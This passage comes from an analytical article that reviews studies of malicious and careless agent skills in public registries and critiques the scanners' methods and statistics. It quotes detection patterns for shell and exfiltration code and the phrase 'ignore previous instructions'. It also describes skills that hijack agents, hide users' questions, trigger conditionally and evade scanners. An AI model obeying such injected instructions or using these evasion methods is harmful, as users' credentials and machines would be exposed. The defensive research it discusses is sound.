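Liu, Wang and colleagues deliberately group negligent and malicious patterns together because both put users at risk, whatever the author intended. A careless skill can leak a user's bank password just as a malicious one can. Someone deciding whether to install a skill may also have no way to tell what its author intended.

Malicious skills and careless ones need different responses. If a skill is malicious, the registry should remove it and check everything else its publisher has uploaded, and users should replace any passwords or keys it could have accessed. If the author was careless, a private message and a corrected version may be enough. Treating careless authors as malicious would harm innocent people. Liu, Chen and colleagues list developers of legitimate security tools among the people a false accusation could hurt, and they made no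 public accusations in ambiguous cases.

Combined figures also cause unnecessary alarm when people repeat them carelessly. The headline of Snyk's own announcement refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but according to the article, 1,467 is the number of skills with any kind of security flaw, and Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

A study can avoid this by reporting risk and intent separately. Pandey and colleagues gave each skill one score for signs of malice and another for exposure, meaning how much harm its capabilities could lead to. By their criteria, 49% of skills carried some risk. Among those with high or critical exposure, 315 had a malicious or suspicious verdict and 1,306 had a benign one. A single combined rate would hide the benign group, whose skills appear honest but could still do serious damage. A language model produced both scores, so the exact numbers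 are uncertain. But the researchers also read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, so the 1,306 are unlikely to be mostly undetected malware.

*OpenSkillRisk* instead divides its 263 risky skills by what the user has authorised. Of these, 139 are malicious under any circumstances. The other 124 may be safe if the user has explicitly approved a limited action, but dangerous if the agent goes beyond the request. For instance, a skill that publishes files to a website is useful to someone who asked to publish them but harmful to someone who only wanted a draft. Scanning the skill's files alone can't determine which of these users will install it.

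## Scanning with rules and a language model

The 26.1% comes from SkillScan, the scanner that Liu, Wang and colleagues built for their December 2025 collection. Its first two stages check the skills, one with text-matching rules and the other with ready-made text checks. In the third stage, a language model reads every skill that either of them flagged. The figures below come from the team's January 15, 2026 preprint, the only version in the research record of Southern Cross University, where one of the researchers works.

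### From a match to a verdict

The first stage wraps a rule-based tool called skill-security-scan. Its rules are mostly regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. These are some of the published examples, in simplified form, with a note on what each one looks for:

```
requests\.(post|put).*https?://   sending data to a web address
os\.environ\[.*\]                 reading an environment variable
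sudo\s|chmod\s+[0-7]{3,4}         taking or changing permissions
curl.*\|.*sh                      downloading a script and running it
base64\.b64decode.*exec           decoding hidden code and running it
```

The rules also search SKILL.md for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for mentions of sensitive locations such as the folder with the user's SSH keys. Liu, Wang and colleagues made the rules broad so that they would miss as little as possible, then used the language model to filter out harmless matches.

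The second stage is LLM Guard, an open-source library for screening text before it reaches a language model. SkillScan uses ten of its scanners, each looking for one thing, such as injected commands, API keys, invisible characters or gibberish that might be disguised code. It isn't entirely clear which ten, because only seven appear in both the main text and the appendix. The main text adds scanners for banned phrases, malicious code and custom patterns, while the appendix adds scanners for personal data, code blocks and excessive length. The researchers also raised the thresholds for gibberish and manipulative language from 0.5 to 0.6, because the scanners had been flagging compressed code and documentation written in an assertive tone.

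A skill becomes a candidate if either stage reports something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then receives the whole skill and descriptions of the 14 patterns. It returns a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the evidence. SkillScan accepts a "vulnerable" verdict at a confidence of 0.6 or more, but requires at least 0.8 to overturn a finding from the rules.

Take the currency skill again, and suppose its author has padded the instructions to a dozen lines so that it survives the length filter. The line that reads `RATES_API_KEY` matches the second rule above, so the skill is a candidate. The line that contacts the exchange-rate service doesn't match the first rule, which covers `post` and `put` but not `get`. LLM Guard probably finds nothing, since the key itself isn't in the file. Claude then has to decide whether sending this key to this service is a problem,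 and what happens next depends on the score:

| Claude's verdict | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.6 or more | Flagged |
| Vulnerable | Below 0.6 | Uncertain, not counted |
| Benign | 0.8 or more | Cleared |
| Benign | Below 0.8 | The rule's finding stands |

Oddly, this means the currency skill stays flagged in the high-severity tier if Claude classifies it as benign with a confidence of 0.75, but drops out of the count if Claude classifies it as vulnerable with a confidence of 0.55.

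The bar is higher because some rules, such as the one for downloading a script and running it, are rarely wrong, and because an attacker's plausible explanation might fool a language model. That's sensible for the download rule, but the same bar also protects the environment-variable rule, which Liu, Wang and colleagues themselves name as a source of many false alarms. They also define a flagged skill as one with a positive final verdict at 0.6 or more, which doesn't fit the last row of the table, so it's unknown how many skills entered the 26.1% through that row.

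The "uncertain" group contains 1,203 candidates. The researchers reviewed 50 of them by hand and found 22 that were vulnerable, 19 that were not, and 9 on which the reviewers disagreed. So Claude's middling scores were about right, and excluding the whole group probably omits about 500 vulnerable skills.

Claude's verdicts also vary a little. Out of 200 skills, 11 got a different verdict when the researchers ran the classifier again, and 18 did when they reworded the prompt. In total, 22 skills changed in at least one of the two tests. The researchers estimate that this could move the 26.1% by about 1.4 percentage points in the worst case, assuming that only the cases where Claude overrules a rule are unstable. If 11% of all candidates changed in the same direction, the shift would be 4.5 points, although changes in opposite directions would normally partly cancel out.

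This stage is hard to repeat because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and requests to retired models fail. Anthropic retired the model on October 28, 2025, more than a month before the crawl, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. The researchers may have used a cloud platform run by one of Anthropic's partners, which set their own retirement dates, but their software list gives only "Claude API".

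### What reaches the language model

The first two stages produced 12,847 candidates, or 41% of the collection. The rules alone supplied 11,575 of them (90.1%) and LLM Guard alone supplied 1,144 (8.9%). Only 128 (1.0%) came from both. In the third stage, SkillScan dropped a little over a third of the candidates, leaving 8,126.

The overlap of 128 skills between the rules and LLM Guard is smaller than chance would produce. The rules picked out 37.6% of all skills, so if LLM Guard had chosen its 1,272 skills independently of the rules, about 478 would have been on both lists. Instead, LLM Guard tended to pick skills the rules had not. Liu, Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the two tools complement each other, and it could be that LLM Guard reacts to prose while the rules react mainly to code. But many of LLM Guard's findings could also be noise, or it may not have run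 on every skill. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,144 candidates that only LLM Guard picked were confirmed by Claude, which would help to decide between these explanations.

Claude reads only the candidates, so a skill that gets past both earlier stages is lost, however good the model is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a malicious PowerPoint skill that could be such a case. Its "backup" script stores the attacker's address on one line and uploads the user's file a few lines later with `requests.post(url, ...)`. The first rule above needs the command and the address on the same line, so it doesn't match. (The real rule may be broader than the simplified one.)

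Zhao and colleagues use this skill to argue that a scanner has to analyze instructions and code together, because the step in SKILL.md looks routine and uploading a file isn't malicious in itself. Their scanner uses a language model to translate each instruction into a simple program statement. It then connects these statements to the bundled code and uses fixed rules to trace where the data goes. Across five different language models, it averaged 95.2% recall and 80.2% precision on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. They designed it partly because they distrust scanners in which a model makes the final judgement, since those results change with the model.

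*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports on a single skill scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, run with different models and the same auditing instructions. Recall was close to 100% with the strongest models, and the rate of false alarms varied considerably between models. A newer model in SkillScan's third stage would therefore probably discard more harmless matches, but it couldn't add any candidates.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) independently tested what appear to be the first two stages. It ran a dozen scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones from ClawHub. One was Skill Security Scan, which is probably the tool inside SkillScan, though perhaps in another version. It flagged 8.7% of the malicious skills and 21.5% of the benign ones, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than those it didn't. LLM Guard did better, flagging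 44.6% of the malicious skills and 30.4% of the benign ones. Together the two tools would have caught at most 53.3% of the malicious skills, and fewer if they flagged any of the same ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report a recall of 91.2% for their rules. The two results aren't directly comparable. SkillScan looks for careless practices as well as malice, and a rule that reliably finds unpinned dependencies may be no use against attackers. A language model also wrote most of the malicious skills in the benchmark, although Guo and colleagues ran each of those in an isolated environment to check that the attack worked. The settings must have differed too, since LLM Guard flagged only 4% of skills in the December scan. Still, the benchmark shows that rules with high recall for "vulnerabilities" don't necessarily have high recall for malicious skills.

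### The results and whether they fit together

SkillScan flagged 8,126 of the 31,132 skills. A skill can appear in several of the four categories, but only in one severity tier.

| | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Any vulnerability** | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Data exfiltration | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | 2,296 | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | 209 | 0.7% |
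| **High severity** | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| **Medium severity** | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| **Low severity only** | 3,985 | 12.8% |

Almost half of the flagged skills have nothing worse than an unpinned dependency or excessive permissions. A reader who hears that one skill in four is vulnerable will probably imagine something more serious.

A later scan with a stricter standard found far fewer problems. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) covers 1,587 skills from 75 GitHub repositories. Three outside analysts checked the scanner's findings against the files and confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities, about one for every 39 skills. The researchers then wrote a working attack for each one. The repositories weren't a random sample, and the scanner may have missed some vulnerabilities, so the true rate in December could well have been higher than one in 39. But a good part of the gap between the two scans must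 exist because SkillScan counted practices without requiring proof that they were exploitable.

Some of SkillScan's published counts contradict each other. The counts for the four categories add up to 10,309, which is 2,183 more than the number of flagged skills. At most 2,183 skills can therefore be in two or more categories, but the paper reports 3,594.

The severity tiers have a similar problem. Every data exfiltration and prompt injection pattern has medium or high severity, so all the skills in those two categories should be among the 4,141 in the top two tiers. There are 4,133 skills with data exfiltration. According to the paper, 42% of the 209 prompt injection skills also have data exfiltration, which leaves about 121 that don't. The two categories therefore contain about 4,254 skills, which is more than 4,141 even without counting skills whose only serious problem is something else,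 such as obfuscated code.

Neither error affects the 26.1% figure. But the counts can't all come from the same final list of skills, so the breakdowns by category and severity are less reliable than their reported precision implies.

### Is prompt injection rare?

Only 209 skills, or 0.7%, had prompt injection. Liu, Wang and colleagues think the number is low both because prompt injection is rare and because it is hard to detect, and there is evidence for each explanation.

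Detection is difficult because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in many ways. The keyword rules catch "ignore previous instructions", but they are unlikely to catch a request to help the user by backing up important configuration files to "our secure cloud storage", which is close to an example in the paper's list of missed skills. If LLM Guard doesn't flag the skill either, it never reaches Claude. The scanners in *MalSkillBench* were also worse at catching prompt injections than attacks in code. Cisco's rule-based scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks in code and 18.7% of the prompt injections. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, caught 99.2% and 74.8%.

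Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. Only 12 of them targeted the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its goals or overriding its instructions. Most told the user or agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite. This makes sense for attackers, since ordinary malware is reliable and an injected instruction works only if the agent follows it. But two accounts had published 81% of the 703, so the collection mostly reflects two publishers' preferences. It also started from public reports, which leave out attacks that nobody detected.

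SkillScan's validation includes a recall figure for prompt injection, which should help estimate how many skills contain it. Of the 200 hand-labelled skills, 37 contained prompt injection, and SkillScan found 78.4% of them. At that recall, the 209 flagged skills would imply a true total not much above 250, and prompt injection would indeed be rare.

The sample of 200 skills contained 37 with prompt injection, but at a rate of 0.7% it should contain one or two. Including extra flagged skills doesn't explain the difference, because only 2.6% of flagged skills had prompt injection. The researchers may have deliberately searched for such skills, as they did for a different sample of 1,218, but they don't report doing so for this one. If they did, the 78.4% depends on how they searched, since a keyword search would mostly turn up skills that a keyword scanner can find. If they didn't, then 18.5%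 of an ordinary sample had prompt injection, and the scan missed nearly all of it in the full collection. The 0.7% is best read as the share of skills with prompt injection of a kind that SkillScan can recognise.

### The validation on 200 skills

Laid out in full, SkillScan's results on the hand-labelled skills are these:

| | Vulnerable | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 52 | 8 | 60 |
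| **Not flagged** | 11 | 129 | 140 |
| **Total** | 63 | 137 | 200 |

Of the 8 false alarms, 4 were security tools, 2 were harmless requests to well-known services, and 2 were documentation snippets that showed dangerous code without running it. Of the 11 missed skills, 5 assembled a web address from pieces so that no rule matched, 4 described something harmful in innocent language, and 2 downloaded code only under certain conditions. An attacker who knows how SkillScan works could use any of these three methods on purpose.

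For the precision of 86.7% and the recall of 82.5%, Liu, Wang and colleagues report 95% margins of error of 4.7 and 5.3 percentage points. These margins are too small. The usual approximation for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.867$ and $n = 200$, this formula gives the published margin of 4.7 points. But precision is a share of the flagged skills, and there were only 60 of those, so its margin should be 8.6 points. Recall is a share of the 63 vulnerable skills, so its margin should be 9.4 points instead of 5.3. The researchers used the Wilson method, a slightly different formula that gives almost the same widths. With the right denominators, the Wilson intervals are about 76% to 93% for precision and about 71% to 90% for recall.

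The researchers did use the smaller denominators for the separate categories, which gave margins of roughly 8 to 14 points. They warned readers not to rely on those results but called the overall figures reliable, even though the overall figures are about as uncertain as those for the most precise category.

The precision figures for the four categories also don't match any whole number of skills. For example, SkillScan found 78.4% of the 37 skills with prompt injection, which must be 29 skills. If it flagged 32 skills for prompt injection, its precision would be 90.6%, and if it flagged 33, it would be 87.9%, but the published figure is 89.2%. The 91.2% recall for the rules alone has the same problem, since 57 of 63 skills is 90.5% and 58 of 63 is 92.1%. Perhaps some of these figures count individual findings instead of skills, but the paper doesn't mention that. The overall precision and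 recall do match whole numbers of skills, at 52 of 60 and 52 of 63.

An appendix compares SkillScan with three established code-checking tools (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code) on 50 vulnerable and 50 benign skills. SkillScan found 82% of the vulnerable skills. The other tools found 58% to 68%, and none of the prompt injections. SkillScan plausibly does better here because tools made for ordinary code don't analyze instructions. But all four precision figures are impossible in the same way as before, and in a different appendix the researchers write that they never made such a comparison.

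The main text describes the 200 skills as a sample balanced by source and structure, but according to an appendix, the researchers also included extra skills that SkillScan had flagged. Skills that SkillScan missed would then be underrepresented in the sample, which makes recall look better than it is. Weighting flagged and unflagged skills by their shares of the collection lowers recall only slightly, from 82.5% to about 80%.

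The researchers used a different correction, which weights skills by whether they are truly vulnerable, and report that recall rises to 83.8%. This figure can't be right because recall is calculated only from vulnerable skills. These all get the same weight, so recall must stay at 82.5%.

### Comparing groups of skills

According to the paper's abstract, skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to contain vulnerabilities than skills with only instructions. But the two rates are 40.6% and 24.2%, a ratio of 1.68.

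The 2.12 is an odds ratio. A group's odds are its share of vulnerable skills divided by its share of non-vulnerable ones, which is 40.6/59.4 (0.68) for skills with scripts and 24.2/75.8 (0.32) for the others. Dividing 0.68 by 0.32 gives about 2.1. Odds ratios are a standard measure, but they are close to the ratio of the rates only when the outcome is rare, and this one affects a quarter to two-fifths of skills. It would be correct to say "1.68 times as likely", since 40.6% divided by 24.2% is 1.68.

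Even the 1.68 reflects how often skills are flagged more than how dangerous they are. Most of the sample rules match code, so a skill with scripts has more text that could trigger one. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect when they say that complex skills naturally contain more security-relevant code. As noted earlier, they may also have counted skills with shared scripts as having no scripts.

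At least the rates for scripts fit the collection. With 3,574 skills at 40.6% and 27,558 at 24.2%, the overall rate comes to 26.1%, as it should. The overall rate is an average of the two groups, so it always has to lie between them. Several other comparisons fail this check:

| Group | Rate in the group | Rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more outside dependencies | 47.9% | 36.8% |
| More than 500 lines | 44.5% | 27.3% |
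| Updated in the last 90 days | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| More than 100 GitHub stars | 35.2% | 46.1% |

In every row, both rates are above the overall rate of 26.1%, so the first three comparisons can't cover all 31,132 skills, although the researchers label them that way. The figures for dependencies, length and stars most likely come from the sample of 1,218 skills, because 38.7% of that sample was vulnerable, which lies between the two rates in each of these rows. The researchers deliberately included extra skills with scripts and extra rare vulnerabilities in the sample. Their finding that popular repositories have fewer vulnerable skills, which they interpret as a possible benefit of community scrutiny, may therefore not hold for the whole collection.

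The comparison by maintenance doesn't fit that sample either, because both of its rates are above 38.7%. Perhaps it covers only skills with a known update date. It's also unclear where the skills with no update in the previous 90 days came from. Anthropic introduced the format on October 16, 2025, at most 76 days before the December crawl, so almost every skill should have been created within those 90 days and count as updated. The researchers conclude that recent maintenance doesn't indicate whether a skill is secure, which may well be true, but this comparison can't show it.

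### How much of the top tier is malicious

The paper's abstract describes the 5.2% of skills with a high-severity pattern as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". In one of two checks relevant to this claim, the researchers manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills and found clear signs of malice in 23.

The other is a small pilot in which they ran 25 skills in isolated containers and recorded network traffic and access to files. They chose skills with high severity, a confidence of at least 0.85, and a clear pattern of sending data out or reading credentials. Of these, 18 (72%) did what the scan had predicted, 4 tried something suspicious without a clear result, and 3 were legitimate security tools. (Elsewhere in the paper the researchers write that they ran no skills at all, so the pilot was probably a late addition.)

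The 72% and 26.4% figures measure different things, although both samples came from the most suspicious skills. The researchers call the behaviour of the 18 skills "malicious" in the appendix and "exploitable" in the main text, but the examples they give are successful reads of credentials and connections to domains that the scan had flagged. The harmless currency skill would do both, so a successful run shows only that the code works as the scanner predicted. Showing that a skill is exploitable would normally require attacking it, and the researchers did not report attacking any of the 18.

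The 72% is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 skills. The true share among similar skills could be from about 52% to 86%. The share is probably lower in the rest of the tier, where Claude was less confident or the pattern was less clear.

The researchers found clear signs of malice in 23 skills, or 0.07% of the collection. This is a minimum, because they report manually reviewing the intent of only 87 of the 1,619 high-severity skills, and the other 64 they reviewed remained ambiguous. Neither check supports calling all the high-severity skills "likely malicious", so this 5.2% of the collection is better treated as a list of skills to examine first.

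## Confirming malicious intent by running the skills

Researchers can check a suspicious skill by running it somewhere safe and watching what it does. The 0.16% figure comes from a study described in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a version of *Do Not Mention This to the User* under another title. The researchers collected 98,380 skills, ran the ones that looked suspicious, and reviewed by hand the ones that misbehaved.

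| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 20.6% |

### Sixty seconds in a container

The initial screening resembles SkillScan. Regular expressions search each skill for 14 patterns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checks SKILL.md for the three that depend most on wording: attempts to override instructions, hidden instructions, and language that pushes the agent towards unsafe actions. Any skill that matches is then run as a test.

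Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate skill in its own Docker container, a disposable, isolated environment, with 2 GB of memory and a 60-second time limit. They planted fake API keys and SSH keys as bait. Monitoring tools logged network traffic, file changes, and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or a connection. The researchers recorded outgoing traffic without forwarding it, so nothing reached an attacker. However, if a skill fetched its harmful code from an attacker's server, they could presumably observe only the attempt to download it.

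To activate each skill, the researchers called its documented entry points. They also had GPT-5.2 write a typical, an unusual and an adversarial request based on the skill's name, description and entry points, and they ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

Suppose the currency skill is a candidate and its author is a thief. The decoy keys had names starting with `AWS_`, `API_`, `SECRET_` or `TOKEN_`. The script looks for `RATES_API_KEY`, which starts with none of these, so unless somebody sets that variable separately, Python stops with an error and the log contains nothing suspicious. If the thief had named the variable `API_KEY`, the script would have sent the decoy to the thief's server, and the log would have recorded it. But an honest version would also send the decoy, to the exchange-rate service, so somebody still has to check who owns the server and whether the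 documentation mentions it.

In all, 762 candidates did at least one thing on the researchers' list: sending out a decoy key, contacting an undocumented domain or sending unexpected data, decoding and running hidden code, or using administrator rights unexpectedly. Two authors independently reviewed each skill. They read the logs and the code, compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation, and gave a verdict with a confidence of 1 (uncertain), 2 (probable) or 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2.

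"Confirmed" can therefore mean that two people thought malice was probable. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a standard that is stricter in one respect. It counts a suspicious ClawHub skill as malicious only if the log of its test run contains a concrete trace of harm that the researchers can attribute to the skill.

The two reviewers did not confirm the other 605 skills as malicious. Most were legitimate tools with security-related functions, and a smaller number contained unfinished or inactive code.

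### What the malicious skills did

Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills, about four per skill. The most common were downloading and running outside code (159), manipulating the agent's behaviour (119) and collecting credentials (112).

SKILL.md files contained 532 of the 632 vulnerabilities (84.2%), and scripts contained only 8.5%. The researchers conclude that natural language is the main attack surface. That's partly right, but the four patterns they class as attacks through instructions account for only 209 of the 632. At least 323 of the vulnerabilities in SKILL.md must therefore be something else, such as a setup command that downloads and runs a program. A scanner could catch many of these by searching SKILL.md for shell commands, without understanding the prose around them.

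In 115 skills (73.2%), both reviewers found behaviour that a user could not have inferred from the documentation. Of these hidden behaviours, 47.2% were connections to undocumented addresses, 18.4% were conditional triggers and only 11.0% were obfuscated code. As an example of a conditional trigger, the skill Stealth Ops downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, is on a production server and is running outside office hours.

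The paper's abstract highlights that undocumented behaviour appears in 0% of basic attacks and 100% of advanced ones. This is true by definition, because the researchers classified a skill as basic only if it had no such behaviour and as advanced only if it had some.

One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, impersonating brands in 15 industries. All 85 contain the same 26 lines, in which the publisher assures users that their credentials "are never transmitted". They also share a setup step that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

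Without this campaign, 72 malicious skills remain, or 0.07% of the collection. The campaign also explains the apparent difference between the two registries. The malicious rate was 0.19% on skillsmp.com and 0.08% on skills.rest. Judging by its identifier, the campaign was on skillsmp.com, where the rate drops to 0.07% when its skills are excluded.

Someone who installed a random skill from the January collection faced the full 0.16% risk, regardless of who made the skill. But an estimate of how many people publish malicious skills should count the campaign only once. Even the other 72 skills are not all independent, since one family spans three publisher accounts that share infrastructure.

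Liu, Chen and colleagues call a skill a *data thief* if it downloads and runs outside code without overriding the agent's instructions, and an *agent hijacker* if it overrides the instructions without downloading and running outside code. One hijacker, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, is presented as a safety tool and describes its instructions as "unbypassable". Another skill, Slack Bridge, forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

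| | Overrides instructions | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Downloads and runs code** | 8 | 110 |
| **Does not** | 16 | 23 |

The names are a little misleading. Flow Nexus, supposedly a workflow tool, collects credentials and sends them to a fake analytics service. It is not a "data thief" by this definition because the patterns listed for it don't include downloading code.

Only 8 skills do both, when chance would give about 18, and the researchers take this as evidence of two distinct strategies. But 83 of the 85 campaign skills download and run code, and removing the campaign leaves 72 skills. If none of those 83 overrides instructions, which seems likely given their shared template, the remaining 72 include only about 27 data thieves and 16 hijackers. The odds ratio then rises from about 0.1 to about 0.4, which is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance in a sample that small. Much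 of the evidence for two types may therefore come from the one actor behind the campaign.

The test runs may also have been more likely to confirm skills that steal data. A malicious script can do harm as soon as it runs, but an instruction to hide something from the user has no effect until an agent follows it. The main description of the containers lists Ubuntu, Python and Node.js but no agent. If no agent was following the instructions, a skill that attacks only through prose had few ways to trigger an indicator.

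### What the 0.16% leaves out

The 157 skills are a minimum. The largest group that could contain more is the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers classified these as likely benign and ran only a few of them.

The exceptions come from a test set, for which Liu, Chen and colleagues drew 150 unflagged skills at random, read their code and ran them in the sandbox. They replaced 12 because the two reviewers disagreed about them. Even if all 12 were harmless, finding no malicious skills in a sample of 150 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2%. That would be nearly 1,900 malicious skills among the 94,093, or 12 times as many as the study confirmed. The true number is probably much lower, but the sample is too small to show that.

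The study probably had enough computing time to run every skill. At a minute each, the unflagged skills would need about 1,570 hours of container time, or roughly a day on the study's 64-core server with one container per core (several days with repeated runs). Reviewing the results would have been harder. If 5% of these skills had triggered an indicator, the two reviewers would have had another 4,700 to read.

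Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills, whether or not they looked suspicious. A language model that read the files flagged 303 skills as threats. The test runs flagged 44, and only 11 of those were among the 303. Running only the 303 would have missed the other 33, so a first filter can discard most of what a test run would flag. Those 33 skills are not necessarily attacks, because the flags are scores from a language model, and the runs reported only three kinds of threat, two of which often produce false alarms.

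A single run also covers little of what a skill can do. Half of the skills in that study showed evidence that they could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the test. One family of skills had a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, so the test runs never started it.

### Are "dormant triggers" malicious code?

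Another 4,130 skills were candidates that Liu, Chen and colleagues ran but did not confirm. The researchers reviewed a random tenth of them and sorted these 413 skills into three groups:

| Group | Share | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| "Dormant triggers" that did not activate within 60 seconds | 93.2% | 385 |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | 20 |
| Missed attacks | 1.9% | 8 |

The missed attacks store something harmful in one session and run it in a later one, which a single-session test can't catch. If the 1.9% rate held across all 4,130 candidates, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, and the overall rate would rise to 0.24%. Because the sample included only 8 such cases, the number of additional malicious skills could be from about 40 to 155.

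The 93.2% could change the malicious rate far more. If all of those skills were malicious, the collection would contain about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the rate would be about 4.1% instead of 0.16%.

The researchers' wording leaves it unclear whether this group is confirmed malware. In one appendix, they call it dormant malware and describe triggers that wait for a production server or administrator rights, but they also call these skills potential threats that nobody can confirm without longer monitoring. In another appendix, they write that the 4,130 include "an unknown number" of dormant threats, which would be odd if they had established that 93.2% of a random sample were malware.

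The groups suggest that most of the 93.2% is not malware. They add up to 100%, but none of them is for harmless skills that happened to match a pattern. There must have been many such skills, since the published patterns match any HTML comment and would flag the harmless currency skill just for reading its key. These skills are neither security tools nor missed attacks, so they could only have been counted as "dormant triggers".

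The 605 skills that the reviewers had already rejected support the same conclusion. More than 300 of them were benign tools, but 4.9% of the 4,130 is only about 200, so some benign tools probably ended up in the dormant group as well. The researchers also reported only the 157 to the registries. If they had considered the dormant skills in their sample malicious, they would have had hundreds more to report.

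A "dormant trigger" seems to be any code that matched a suspicious pattern but did nothing suspicious in the test. Some of this code may well be malicious, though the study gives no way to tell how much.

Zhao and colleagues have a better way to record such cases. They count a run as refuting a suspicion only if the suspicious operation demonstrably took place under full monitoring. Otherwise, including when the agent refuses or time runs out, they record the result as inconclusive. By that standard, a large part of the 4,130 would probably be inconclusive.

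### How reliable the 157 are

Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, the registries removed 147 within 30 days and the rest later. The researchers regard the removals as independent validation, and they are some evidence that the skills were malicious, because maintainers can see user reports and an author's history. But the researchers supplied evidence with their reports, and they describe the same registries as doing no vetting. A registry also loses little by removing a reported skill, even a harmless one. The removals would be more convincing if we knew how often these registries reject reports.

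The reported precision of 99.6% comes from a test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The researchers split these into five parts of 60 and found an average of 0.6 false positives per part, or 3 in total. With 3 false positives, precision can be at most 150/153, or 98.0%. The published figure matches 150/150.6, so the researchers may have used the average per part instead of the total.

The test was too easy to be very informative, though a precision of 98% would still be excellent. Its malicious skills came from the 157 that the same procedure had already confirmed. Its benign skills came from those that the first step had not flagged, which left out the hard cases, including the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox but turned out to be legitimate or unclear. The 3 false positives are also hard to explain, since a skill that the first step doesn't flag normally never reaches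 the test run.

The figures for agreement between the reviewers are also inconsistent. The paper reports 94.5% agreement on the 762 skills, a kappa of 0.89, and 9 disagreements. But 94.5% agreement would mean 42 disagreements, and 9 disagreements would mean 98.8% agreement. If each reviewer called about 157 skills malicious, kappa would be about 0.83 with 42 disagreements and 0.96 with 9, instead of the reported 0.89. The 9 may be only the cases that the reviewers had to re-examine together.

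All of these values would indicate good agreement. A more serious limitation is that the same two people wrote the detection patterns, reviewed the skills and labelled the vulnerabilities, so they could share a mistaken idea of what counts as malicious. A blinded review, with a reported kappa of 0.85, offers some protection against this.

The examples are more convincing than the statistics. One of the 157 skills is a calculator containing a reverse shell, code that gives an attacker control of the user's machine, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for that. The 85 campaign skills include a promise never to transmit credentials, yet they install a program from the attacker's server. Most of the 157 are probably malicious, and the main uncertainty is how many other malicious skills there are.

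### Searching by attention instead of running

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) reports a search of 134,934 skills, none of which the researchers ran. About three quarters came from the registry Lobehub, 30,228 from ClawHub and 2,512 from skills.sh.

Locate-and-Judge uses a language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of a text. The premise is that a malicious instruction works only if the agent attends to it. A program splits SKILL.md into passages such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small language model reads the whole file, and the program ranks the passages by the attention they receive. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads only the top five and decides whether any is malicious. This used about a third as much text per skill as giving DeepSeek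 the full file, and the DeepSeek part of the scan cost about $34.

For comparison, the researchers also had DeepSeek read every skill in full. Two researchers then read the files of 359 flagged skills. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be offensive security tools and 27 to be false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121.

The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. Counting the security tools as false alarms would lower it to 55%, and counting the disputed skills as false alarms too would lower it to 36%. Because a third of the cases are disputed, the precision depends heavily on which skills the reviewers count as malicious.

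The attention method flagged 109 of the 131 skills. DeepSeek found the other 22 when it read the full text. Of those, 13 were one-line installers that the program had not separated from the surrounding text. But the attention method did much better on skills that hide an attack in otherwise useful documentation, finding 68 of 82, while the full reading found 37.

There are three recall figures for the method, and they measure different things:

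| Test | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with planted attacks | 11 of 21 | 52.4% |
| All confirmed malicious skills | 109 of 131 | 83% |
| Sample for comparing scanners | 62 of 65 | 95.4% |

The lower two rows include only malicious skills that at least one search had flagged, so they leave out any that both searches missed. The 21 planted attacks avoid this problem, but they are few and artificial. The real recall on these registries is unknown. The two searches had 59 malicious skills in common, which would suggest a total of about 150 if the searches were independent. Since both relied on DeepSeek for the verdict, they probably missed some of the same skills, and the total is likely to be higher. Neither search looked for malicious code in scripts outside SKILL.md.

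The 131 skills are 0.10% of the collection, between the January study's 0.07% and 0.16%. This is mildly reassuring for both studies, but their registries and definitions differ, and Etteib and colleagues confirmed malicious intent from the text alone.

### Comparing runs with and without the skill

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, address two weaknesses of an ordinary test run: the environment may lack whatever sets off the harmful code, and the agent might have done the suspicious thing anyway. Their system works as follows:

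1. A language model works out what the skill needs to access and do for its advertised purpose.
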